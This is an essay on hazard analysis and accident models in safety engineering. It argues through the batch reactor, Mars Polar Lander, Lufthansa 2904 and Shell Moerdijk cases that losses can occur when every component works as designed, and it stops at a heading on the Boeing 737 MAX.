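# Hazard analysis when every component works as designed: accident models for complex software and machine learning

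## What does it mean for a loss to occur when every part works as designed?

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out, before a system goes into use, how it could injure someone or destroy something. Every analysis relies on an accident model, a general idea of why accidents happen. In the most common model, accidents happen because something fails. For example, a valve sticks, a pipe corrodes, or an operator skips a step. Engineers who use this model look for the parts that could fail, then strengthen them or add spares. Since computers took over control of plants and vehicles, some safety researchers have argued that this approach misses accidents in which every part does what it was designed to do but the combination is still dangerous. One of their standard examples is a small accident at a chemical plant around 1980.

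### The batch reactor

Trevor Kletz's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981) described the accident in a safety newsletter for the chemical company ICI. The computer-controlled reactor belonged to another firm and worked in repeated batches. In each batch the vessel filled, the reaction ran and the vessel emptied, so the right setting for a valve changed from one stage to the next. The reaction gave off heat, which a reflux condenser removed by using cooling water to turn vapour from the vessel back into liquid.

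The computer's program contained one instruction for trouble. If a fault occurred on the plant, the computer was to leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. Then, one day:

1. The reactor received its catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction.
2. The computer began to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser. The flow was still low.
3. A signal reached the computer that the oil in a gearbox was low.
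4. The computer sounded the alarm and held all its settings, including the low flow of cooling water.
5. The operators went looking for the cause of the low oil level and found that the level was normal. The signal was false.
6. By then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

The instruction to hold the settings after a fault makes sense when a plant is running steadily, because the settings of a moment ago were fine and holding them gives the operators time to think. In the middle of a change it is a bad idea, because the computer then holds a value that was meant to be temporary. Kletz blamed this kind of blanket instruction and wanted engineers to consider each fault separately for each stage of operation.

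### Did nothing fail?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, retold the story in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004). She concluded that every component, including the software, had worked as specified, and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss. She repeated this conclusion in her main book, *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011).

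Her 2004 retelling leaves out what the operators found at the gearbox. She cites a 1982 publication by Kletz, probably his symposium paper *Human Problems With Computer Control* (Kletz, 1982) rather than the newsletter, so the detail may have been missing from her source. The detail matters because an instrument that signals low oil when the oil is normal is not doing its job. Kletz does not explain what was wrong with the instrument, and a specification could conceivably tolerate the occasional false signal, but one component appears to have failed.

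This weakens the argument less than one might think. If the gearbox really had been short of oil, the computer would have sounded the same alarm and held the same low flow, and the reactor would still have overheated. A fault signal from any other instrument, true or false, would have had the same effect at that stage of the batch.

Suppose fault signals arrive at random, averaging λ per hour, and each batch has w hours during which holding the cooling at its current level would leave it too low. If both numbers are small, the chance that a batch overheats is about λ × w. Better sensors reduce λ, and a better oil sensor would have prevented this particular loss, so Leveson goes too far when she writes that more reliable components would not have helped. But λ never falls to zero, because real faults also occur, and the instruction existed to deal with them. Changing the instruction or the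 order of operations can bring w to zero, which removes this danger however often the sensors give false signals.

Leveson's lecture slides *System Safety* (2009) contain a fix of the second kind. Water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added to the reactor, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Getting a requirement right is hard even after the accident has shown what was missing. A trickle of water would satisfy the literal wording of both rules, and Kletz reports that the flow in the accident was low, not zero. The rule should specify a minimum flow that is enough for the heat the reaction is about to produce.

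### Loss, hazard, failure, reliability and safety

The dispute over the gearbox turns on definitions, and everyday speech runs several of them together.

A loss is any outcome that is unacceptable to the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. In their handbook for analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) include death, injury, property damage, pollution, mission failure and damage to reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in its environment. For the people living near the reactor, the hazard was a plant venting its contents into the air. A stuck valve would be a possible cause of that hazard rather than a hazard itself. Whether anyone breathed in the contents depended on the wind and on who was outside. Analysts focus on hazards because they are the last point at which the designers still have some control,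 and the plant's designers could not control the wind.

Under Leveson's narrow definition, a component fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Kletz's newsletter also describes a clear failure. A microprocessor was supposed to switch off all its outputs if the power went off for more than 20 seconds, but instead it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

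Reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time under given conditions, while safety is the absence of losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant it goes into.

So a system can be reliable or safe without being both. A chemical plant may reliably make its product to specification for years and still be unsafe because it leaks poison into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but ignoring it is the safe choice when following it would cause an accident. The two properties can also conflict. In one of Leveson's examples, a stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it does so at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

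Leveson concludes from such cases that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is logically correct, but it gives little help in deciding how much reliability is worth in a particular plant, where it may be worth a great deal. For example, the relief valve on the batch reactor opened when it should have, and the vessel might have burst if the valve had stuck closed.

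### Two kinds of accident

Leveson distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts stop meeting their requirements and this causes the loss, perhaps through a cascade of further failures. Engineers usually treat the failures as random events and estimate how often they will happen. In a component interaction accident, the loss arises from the way the parts act on one another, sometimes without any failure. These accidents are not random in the same sense, because the flaw is in the design from the start and produces the same result whenever the same circumstances recur.

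In 2004 Leveson still called the second kind "system accidents", a term she took from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it slightly differently. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, which then combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The batch reactor accident fits Perrow's description rather well when the account includes the false alarm, because a trivial failure in a gearbox instrument occurred while a cooling valve was halfway through its travel.

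Leveson and Thomas report a clearer case from Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars all disabled themselves during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The sensors had correctly detected that the cars were moving with their engines off, and the ferry was operating normally.

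The people who designed the device and never thought of ferries could be said to have failed, if the designers count as part of the system. Kletz takes a similar view of the reactor. He suspected that the most serious hazards of computers came from faults of analysis, more than from faults in the equipment or the program. A team had carried out a hazard and operability type of study on the plant, a structured review in which engineers ask what would happen if a flow, a temperature or a pressure departed from its intended value. The study was supposed to find this danger but missed it. The team never looked into how the computer would behave and treated it as a "black box" that would do what they wanted.

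The claim that no component failed therefore always depends on where we draw the system's boundary. For the ferry, it holds if the boundary includes the cars, the devices, the ship and the passengers but excludes the design office. I think this boundary is legitimate because it has a practical use. Someone who checks every part inside it against its requirements will find nothing to repair.

### The senses of "working as designed"

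"Works as designed" can mean that a component met its written specification or that it did what its designers intended. An inspector can check the first against the specification, but has to ask the designers about the second or guess.

"Intended" has to refer here to the behaviour the designers had in mind, not the result they hoped for. If it also covered results, no part that contributed to a loss, such as an overheated reactor, could count as working as designed, and the phrase would be useless.

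Both claims are often true. The reactor's computer followed its instruction, and the people who wrote the instruction wanted it to hold the settings when a fault appeared. Leveson and Thomas describe a more alarming case involving navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. Following a test plan, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had deliberately made the weapons software substitute another missile when the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about this feature.

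When a specification is incomplete, software can work as designed in one sense but not the other. Leveson's slides list three ways in which software can be highly reliable, and "correct" in the programmer's sense, but still unsafe. It may correctly implement a requirement that is dangerous, as at the reactor. The requirements may omit something that safety depends on. Or the program may do something that nobody intended and the requirements don't mention. A program of this last kind can meet its specification and still surprise the people who programmed it, so it works as designed only in the first sense.

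### Why software makes the difference matter

Even a perfectly designed pump wears out. For most of the history of engineering, much of the danger came from this kind of deterioration, so it made sense to spend effort on preventing it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) points out that computers do not wear out or stop at random. Software contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. The error is then in the requirements, which either rest on wrong or incomplete assumptions about the plant and what the software has to do, or omit a state that the plant or its surroundings can enter.

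Leveson holds that most software-related losses happen this way. She cites her own book and a 1992 paper, which is thin support for a claim about present-day systems. She also writes that software does not "fail" unless the hardware beneath it does, which is hard to reconcile with her own definition of failure. A program with a coding mistake does not meet its requirements, so by that definition it has failed. Kletz compared such mistakes to time bombs that go off when the right combination of freak conditions occurs. Still, a coding mistake differs from a random event like a fatigue crack because it produces the same wrong output every time the same conditions recur.

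The traditional remedies work poorly for the same reason. Spare parts protect against random breakdowns because two pumps seldom break at once, but two copies of the reactor's program would both have held the cooling water at its low value. Using separately written versions can also create new problems. Leveson reports that on one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem found in flight testing came from the extra code that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Testing is also limited, because it can cover only a small part of what a large program might do.

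Engineers fit the behaviour of a learned component, such as an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, to data instead of writing it down as rules. Leveson observes that there can be no failure without requirements, stated or assumed. For a learned component, so much of the requirement may never have been written down that it is hard to say what "working as designed" would mean.

### What should a hazard analysis look for?

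If a correct program can release a reactor's contents into the air by following a poor instruction at a bad moment, listing the parts that might break is not enough. Fault trees and similar methods trace losses back to failures, and at the batch reactor they would lead to the gearbox sensor, which explains little about the accident. Kletz advised asking what the computer will do for every possible deviation at every stage of operation. This would have caught the danger, but the number of questions grows quickly. For a plant with 50 input signals and ten stages, the analyst must answer 500 questions if one signal goes wrong at a time, and another 12,250 if two can go wrong together. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, starts instead with the few states that the plant must never enter and the controls that are supposed to keep it out of them.

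## How do failure-based accident models explain losses, and what do they miss?

The simplest accident model, which safety engineers call the chain-of-events model, explains an accident as a series of events, each leading to the next. The chain may branch, and several chains may run in parallel and then join. According to Leveson, the events almost always involve a component failure, a human error or a release of energy, and the links between them are nearly always direct. Direct links leave little room for feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause.

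In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich drew a famous failure-based model as a row of five dominoes, which stood for a worker's social environment and ancestry, the worker's faults, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Heinrich wrote that when the first domino falls, the whole row falls. Hopkins (2023) points out in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that Heinrich retracted this claim within a few pages. People with faults often act safely, and unsafe acts often hurt nobody.

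If an accident is a chain of events, breaking any link prevents it. Dulac and colleagues list three ways to break one: make each part less likely to fail, add spare parts, or put a barrier between one event and the next. They argue that a barrier adds nothing to the other two, because it only creates a new chain that includes the barrier's failure. It does create such a chain, but this is a weak criticism because the new chain needs one more thing to go wrong and is therefore usually less likely.

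### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason thought that investigators paid too much attention to the last person to touch the controls. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations that do harm at once, and pilots, ships' crews and control room staff commit most of them. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff. The effects of these decisions may lie dormant for a long time until a local event triggers them.

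One of Reason's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. But the crew was also understaffed and overworked, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule. The ship was lying nose-down because the tide was unusually high and the dock did not suit the ship. In Reason's view, each cause of such a disaster is necessary and none is sufficient, so the ferry would have stayed upright if any one of them had been absent.

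Reason supported the argument with figures from the American nuclear industry. An industry body had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Operators had started only about 8% of them. Most came from maintenance work or from decisions higher up in the organisation. (These figures describe one industry, and somebody had to decide what counted as a root cause.)

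The Swiss cheese image came later, in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Each layer of defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. If four defences were independent and each had a hole in the wrong place 1% of the time, all four would line up once in 100 million occasions. Hopkins argues that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, usually for organisational reasons, and not because of such extreme bad luck. A cut in the maintenance budget, for example, can open holes in several slices at once.

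Reason drew many versions of the model over the years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes it as one of the most popular models among both practitioners and researchers, and as widely criticised.

### FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

These models explain past accidents. To find dangers in advance, engineers need a procedure, and the three best-known methods each have a different starting point.

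In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and works forward from each failure to its effect on the whole system. The analyst then grades each failure by the severity of its effect. NASA graded Space Shuttle parts this way. Criticality 1 meant that the part's failure could destroy the Shuttle, and 1R meant that a backup might save it. Dulac and colleagues report that more than 4,000 components fell into these two grades, and that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed the Shuttle to fly with problems that were not fully resolved.

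Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of the page, works out what could cause it, then does the same for each cause. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must happen. The tree ends in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The analyst then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

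A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the kind of review the batch reactor's owners carried out, starts with a deviation from the design intent. A team goes through the plant section by section and combines words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure to describe possible deviations. For "less flow" in a cooling pipe, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences and checks whether the plant has protection.

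In an FMEA of the batch reactor, the analyst would consider a false signal from the gearbox sensor, but the computer's response would look harmless unless the analyst checked it at every stage of the batch. A fault tree would start from "reactor overheats" and soon reach "too little cooling water". Most analysts would then list a stuck valve and a dead pump, and would add "computer holds the valve nearly shut" only if they knew about the computer's instruction. A HAZOP team would reach the same point through "less flow" and would need the same knowledge. Any of the three methods could have found the danger, but none directs the analyst to the computer's instruction first.

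### A fault tree with numbers

Suppose a delivery drone has two control channels, either of which can bring it home without the other. The channels fail independently, each once in 1,000 missions. The drone also has two safety functions. One makes it climb when there is an obstacle ahead, and the other makes it descend when it reaches a height limit. Near a tall crane, the two functions can act in turn, making the drone climb and descend repeatedly until its battery runs out and it falls. This happens once in 10,000 missions. Both functions have followed their specifications, and nothing has failed.

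The top event, "drone falls", sits above an OR gate with two branches. One branch is an AND gate joining the two channel failures. The other is the interaction between the safety functions. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *q* is the chance of the interaction, the chance of losing the drone is

P = p² + q − p²q

The last term corrects for missions in which both things happen, and it is small enough to ignore. The table gives the expected number of losses in a million missions.

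| Design | Both channels fail | Unsafe interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Each channel ten times more reliable | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| Original channels, interaction half as frequent | 1 | 50 | 51 |

Making each channel ten times more reliable cuts losses from double failures by a factor of 100, but total losses by only about 1%. Perfect channels would do hardly any better. A third channel would not help either, because it would run the same two safety functions.

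These numbers are invented, and with different ones, improving reliability would be the better choice. If each channel failed once in ten missions, double failures would cause 10,000 losses in a million missions. Making the channels ten times more reliable would then cut the total from about 10,100 to about 200. The two branches contribute equally when p² = q, which in this example means that each channel fails once in 100 missions. Below that rate, the company should spend its next dollar on fixing the interaction unless improving the channels is much cheaper. This may be why the old approach worked well while parts were unreliable and designs were simple.

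Analysts also need to check that the channels are independent. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their sealing rings. Multiplying the failure rates of the three engines would have given a tiny probability that did not apply to this flight. A fault tree can account for a shared cause like this if the analyst gives it its own box.

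The tree can also include the interaction between the safety functions, as in the example above, but only if the analyst thinks of it. An analyst who knew only about the channels would estimate one loss in a million missions, and the company would lose about a hundred times as many drones as predicted.

### Leveson's objections to event chains

Leveson argues that the choice of "root cause" is arbitrary, because every event has earlier events behind it and the label goes to whichever one the investigator stopped at. An investigator who wants someone to blame tends to stop at the first suitable person, who is easy to find because workers seldom follow written procedures exactly. Following them strictly can even bring a workplace to a halt, and workers use this as a form of protest known as working to rule. Leveson therefore finds it unsurprising that investigators attribute 70–80% of accidents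 to operator error.

The links between events are open to choice as well. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. That letter belonged to another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for the step from the request to the wrong entry, including these:

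- The captain entered the name without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The approach chart showed Rozo as "R", but the computer required all four letters.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one.
- The airline had not taught its crews about duplicate beacon names.
- No worldwide standard covered the databases used in flight computers.

Leveson writes that each of the seven fully explains the sequence, which goes too far, because a confusing chart does not explain why nobody checked the entry. It is more accurate to call each one a condition that helped make the crash possible. A good investigation should then report all of them, as Leveson also wants.

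Indirect causes are also hard to fit into a chain. Before the gas disaster at Bhopal in 1984, the plant's owners had cut staff, postponed maintenance and switched off the refrigeration. The event that set off the disaster was a missing metal disk, which a worker had left out while washing some pipes. Leveson argues that something else would have done it if the disk had been in place, and a similar leak had in fact occurred the year before. An event chain has a natural place for the disk. It has no obvious place for several years of budget cuts, which did not lead to the leak at any one moment but made almost any small mistake dangerous. (Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of slow drift towards danger, and Leveson built on his work.)

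Finally, the chain model encourages engineers to add spare parts and safety devices, which can create new dangers. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac and colleagues report that engineers had added the piece as an extra safety feature. They also argue that a second set of sealing rings made the managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* too confident about launching in cold weather, which threatened both sets. These accidents are good evidence against trusting redundancy, but they do not prove the chain model wrong, because each involved a component that failed and an event chain can describe it.

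### How far do the replies go?

Hopkins has written the most direct defence of the Swiss cheese model, which Leveson called a reinvention of the domino model in her 2011 book. Hopkins replies that a falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next, whereas a hole in one slice does nothing to the slice behind it. Each hole is necessary for the accident, but one would normally expect the next barrier to hold. He also rejects her claims that the model assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, leaves out systemic factors and overlooks causes that arose years before the accident.

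Hopkins is largely right on these points. Reason's 1990 paper is mostly about decisions taken far from the accident, and the years of neglect at Bhopal are what it calls latent failures. But Hopkins relies on a detailed diagram from Reason's 1997 book, in which the organisational causes appear beneath the slices. He admits that the simpler, better-known diagram doesn't show where the holes come from and makes it easier to read the model as Leveson does. Leveson is not alone in that reading. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* puts both models in the chain-of-events family, and *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* calls Swiss cheese a "complex linear" model in which several failures combine.

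Every accident has an infinite number of necessary causes, including the fact that the victim came to work that day, so an analyst needs a practical rule for where to stop. Hopkins also suggests one, which is to keep the causes that somebody has the capacity to control. People will still disagree about who could have controlled what, but an analyst using Leveson's methods also has to decide how far up the organisation to go.

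The defence is weaker for accidents in which every part works as designed. Reason allows the trigger to be an unusual state of the system that is "not necessarily abnormal", such as a very high tide, but the other causes are failures of defences or failures by people. For the falling drone, an investigator could reasonably say after the crash that the design review had a hole in it. That finding would not have helped the reviewers see beforehand that they should compare the obstacle function with the height limiter. Reason himself wrote that his idea would lose its value if people could identify latent failures only after a particular accident.

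Fault trees can include events and conditions that are not failures. The standard symbols include one for an external event, which analysts expect to happen in normal use, and one for a condition such as the current mode of operation. The batch reactor accident can therefore be drawn as a tree with no failure at the bottom, in which "computer receives a fault signal" and "cooling flow is still low" are joined by an AND gate.

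Leveson's argument about how people use fault trees is stronger. She says many of them contain a box marked "Software Fails", which she calls useless and misleading. The box doesn't show what the program does, and any probability written in it is likely to be a guess. She does not count how many trees contain one. More recently, she has claimed that no attempt to extend the traditional methods to software has succeeded in practice, but she cites no study to support this. Careful analysts can use the notation to describe a program's behaviour in detail, but they must get that detail from another source.

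HAZOP has the strongest defence of the three methods, and Leveson accepts much of it. She calls it very powerful and agrees that it covers deviations as well as failures. A flow can be too low even when every pipe, valve and computer is working, so a HAZOP team can find interactions that an FMEA would miss. But because the team looks for departures from what the designers wanted, it can miss cases in which they wanted the wrong thing, as with the anti-theft devices on the Washington ferries. A team might still have caught that problem under a heading such as "car moves for another reason", if someone had thought of a ferry or a tow truck. Comparative trials could show how often real teams do this.

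### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow was less interested in better methods of analysis because he thought they could not prevent some accidents. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in certain kinds of system, even if rare.

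The theory places systems on two scales. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling is close dependence between parts, so that a change in one quickly affects the others. When a system has both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and their effects spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called this a system accident and concluded that a system should not be built if such an accident could be catastrophic.

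Unlike Leveson's component interaction accident, Perrow's system accident starts with failures. His 2012 definition requires an unexpected interaction of at least two failures, which then causes a cascade of more. The drone bobbing beside the crane would not qualify, because nothing failed. But neither of his two scales, interaction and coupling, depends on failure. Working parts can also affect one another in unplanned ways, and tight coupling leaves operators just as little time to respond when nothing has failed.

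Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two scales but reject his pessimism. They read him as arguing that every attempt to make such a system safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely. They reply that this holds only if redundancy is the only remedy, and that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive remedies. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions or loosen the links between parts. They can give two connectors different shapes so that nobody can join the wrong wires. They can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

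This reply refutes the general claim, since a single remedy that makes a system simpler is a counterexample. It is less convincing for any particular system. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they give no count or survey to support this. Some of their remedies, such as interlocks and monitoring, also add parts and behaviour that can interact with the rest of the system.

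Researchers who studied what they called high reliability organisations challenged Perrow by pointing to aircraft carriers and American air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues answer that these operations are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This is a good answer for air traffic control because anyone can check the sectors and distances. But the argument becomes circular if people treat a good safety record as proof of loose coupling, because then no safe system could count against Perrow. To avoid this, they need to rate a system's complexity and coupling before they look at its accidents.

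Dulac and colleagues also concede that engineers often choose tight coupling because it makes a system more capable or efficient. How much risk to accept in return is partly a moral and political question, which they say engineers cannot settle. Perrow's advice not to build some systems is one possible answer. Their reply therefore weakens his claim that accidents are inevitable more than it weakens this advice.

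## Which accidents have happened with little or no component failure?

The batch reactor accident was small and poorly documented. Investigators have since studied larger losses in which most or all of the components worked as designed. The best documented is the loss of a spacecraft in 1999.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but never resumed. Because it sent no data during the descent, the cause of the loss can only be inferred. JPL managed the mission, and its Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), the board's chairman, Casani, called the evidence compelling but listed six other possible causes that the board could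 not rule out, including a landing site too rough to survive.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was to shut them down as soon as any one leg signalled. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. The board's reconstruction runs as follows:

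1. About 1,500 metres up, still hanging from its parachute, the lander unfolded its legs. The jolt made at least one sensor signal touchdown for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software read the signal twice in a row and stored the result that this leg had landed.
3. The sensor went back to normal, but the stored result stayed, because no line in the program cleared it.
4. At 40 metres the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on "touchdown". None was, so all three passed.
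5. The software was now free to act on a landing. It found the stored result and shut down the engines.
6. The lander, falling at 13 metres per second, hit the ground at about 22 instead of the planned 2.4.

A false signal could do harm only if it lasted long enough to produce two readings in a row. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never would, one of 20 milliseconds or more always would, and one of *t* milliseconds in between, starting at a random moment, had a (*t* − 10)/10 chance. Engineers later unfolded the legs of the next lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The first test gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds, and the second gave 16, 12 and 25. Each test therefore had one signal long enough to guarantee that the engines would shut down.

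Having three sensors made this worse. If one sensor missed the landing, the others could still detect it, but any of the three could also register a false landing. If each leg had an independent 50% chance of storing a false landing, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

The missing limit was that the engines must keep running until a leg is on the ground. The engineers came close to imposing it. The system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a height the engineers later changed to 40. They also required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load steady. Somebody copied these requirements into the programmers' specification but left out the sentence about not using the data.

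According to the JPL Special Review Board, the project missed several chances to find the mistake. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had produced the false signals. Two weeks later a team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but they had miswired the sensors because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again. The flaw was found only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

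After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree for the landing, which identified the danger of a premature touchdown signal. They were satisfied with the contractor's description of the software and its tests.

The sensors behaved as sensors of that kind normally did when the legs unfolded. The software followed the programmers' specification but broke the system requirement about not using early data, and the board says that it did not behave as intended. Whether the software failed therefore depends on which document is the standard. Leveson's narrow definition of failure favours the programmers' specification, by which the software worked as designed, but this famous accident is not a clear-cut example of an accident without component failure.

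### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a crosswind, ran off the end of the runway, went over an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the University of Bielefeld's compendium of computer-related accidents, one was the first officer, a senior training captain, and the other was a passenger overcome by smoke.

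An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, with reversers that turn the engines' thrust forwards, and with spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. In flight, an open reverser can be fatal. In 1991 one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore kept the reversers and the ground spoilers shut until it had evidence of a landing. Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the two conditions:

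- a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg
- wheels turning at 72 knots or more

Either condition was enough for the spoilers, but the reversers needed the load on both legs. The pilots could not override the software.

At Warsaw, neither condition held at first. The crew had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and came in fast. They landed on the right wheels first, as pilots do in a crosswind, so the left leg carried too little weight. The runway was so wet that the wheels slid on a film of water instead of spinning up. The reversers did not open until nine seconds after touchdown, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway.

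Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that people argued about this accident without numbers and so could not tell which effects mattered. At 75 metres per second, an aircraft covers 675 metres in nine seconds. To stop from that speed in the remaining 1,275 metres, it must decelerate at 2.2 m/s², using the formula v²/2d. If it also had the lost 675 metres, it would need only 1.4 m/s². This rough calculation ignores any slowing during the delay, but it suggests that the delay raised the braking needed by about half, on a surface where braking was already poor. The crew had also landed fast and well past the start of the runway, which left less room for any delay.

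Thomas says that the software operated exactly as designed and that there was no failure, which looks right for the aircraft. He also describes how such a flaw gets through testing. Engineers checked that the system could tolerate one broken sensor, and that nothing would open until several sensors agreed. At Warsaw the software did wait for the sensors to agree, but the wait was nine seconds too long. Nobody had required that an aircraft on the runway be able to brake almost at once, even on one set of wheels in the wet. Afterwards Airbus reduced the required load from 6.3 tonnes to 2.

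The claim that nothing failed is harder to defend if the system includes the airport. According to the summary *Accident Details*, nobody had told the crew about the runway's poor drainage or a change in the wind's direction. A poorly drained runway or an outdated weather report could well count as a component failure.

### Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst. To warm the reactors, they pumped hot ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon, through the fresh catalyst. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, giving off heat and gas. Shell had long assumed that the two did not react under these conditions.

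Gas and liquid from the reactors flowed into a separation vessel, and the gas could then leave for the flare, a tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. Liquid must not get into a flare, because it can damage the pipework or come out of the top as burning droplets. An automatic protection therefore closed the gas outlet when the liquid in the vessel rose too high. This happened on the night of the accident. With the gas trapped, the pressure rose faster than the plant's relief devices could handle, and the equipment exploded, injuring two people.

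At this plant, the missing limit was that gas must always have a way out while the reactors are being heated. The designers of the protection had thought about liquid in the flare. They had not considered that closing the outlet could be more dangerous than leaving it open, which would not have been possible with an inert liquid.

Leveson includes Moerdijk in a list of disasters that did not happen "simply because of component failures". She adds that deliberate features of the control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control. The word "simply" is sensible because the operators were struggling to keep flows and temperatures steady by hand, and an investigator who treats operators as components could find departures from procedure and count them as failures. But the outlet would have closed even if every pump and valve had been working perfectly.

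The table sets out the main parts in the three accidents. The entries for Mars Polar Lander follow the probable cause.

| Accident | Part | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Leg sensors | Signal contact with the ground | Also signalled when the legs unfolded, as in tests |
| | Touchdown software | Stop the engines after two touchdown readings in a row | Stored two early readings and acted on them at 40 metres |
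| | Engines | Stop on command | Stopped |
| Lufthansa 2904 | Load sensors | Show whether both legs carried 6.3 tonnes | Showed that they did not |
| | Wheel-speed sensors | Show whether the wheels were turning at 72 knots | Showed that they were not |
| | Braking software | Keep reversers and spoilers shut in flight | Kept them shut on the runway |
| Shell Moerdijk | Level protection | Keep liquid out of the flare | Closed the outlet, which also trapped the gas |
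| | Flare | Burn the gas that reached it | Received no gas from the vessel |

In all three cases, a protection against one danger caused another. The lander could tip over if its engines stopped late and crash if they stopped early. An aircraft needs its reversers on the ground, but using them in the air is deadly. The outlet at Moerdijk had to hold back liquid but let gas through. In each case, the engineers had built one requirement into the controls and had left out or lost the other.

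### The Boeing 737 MAX

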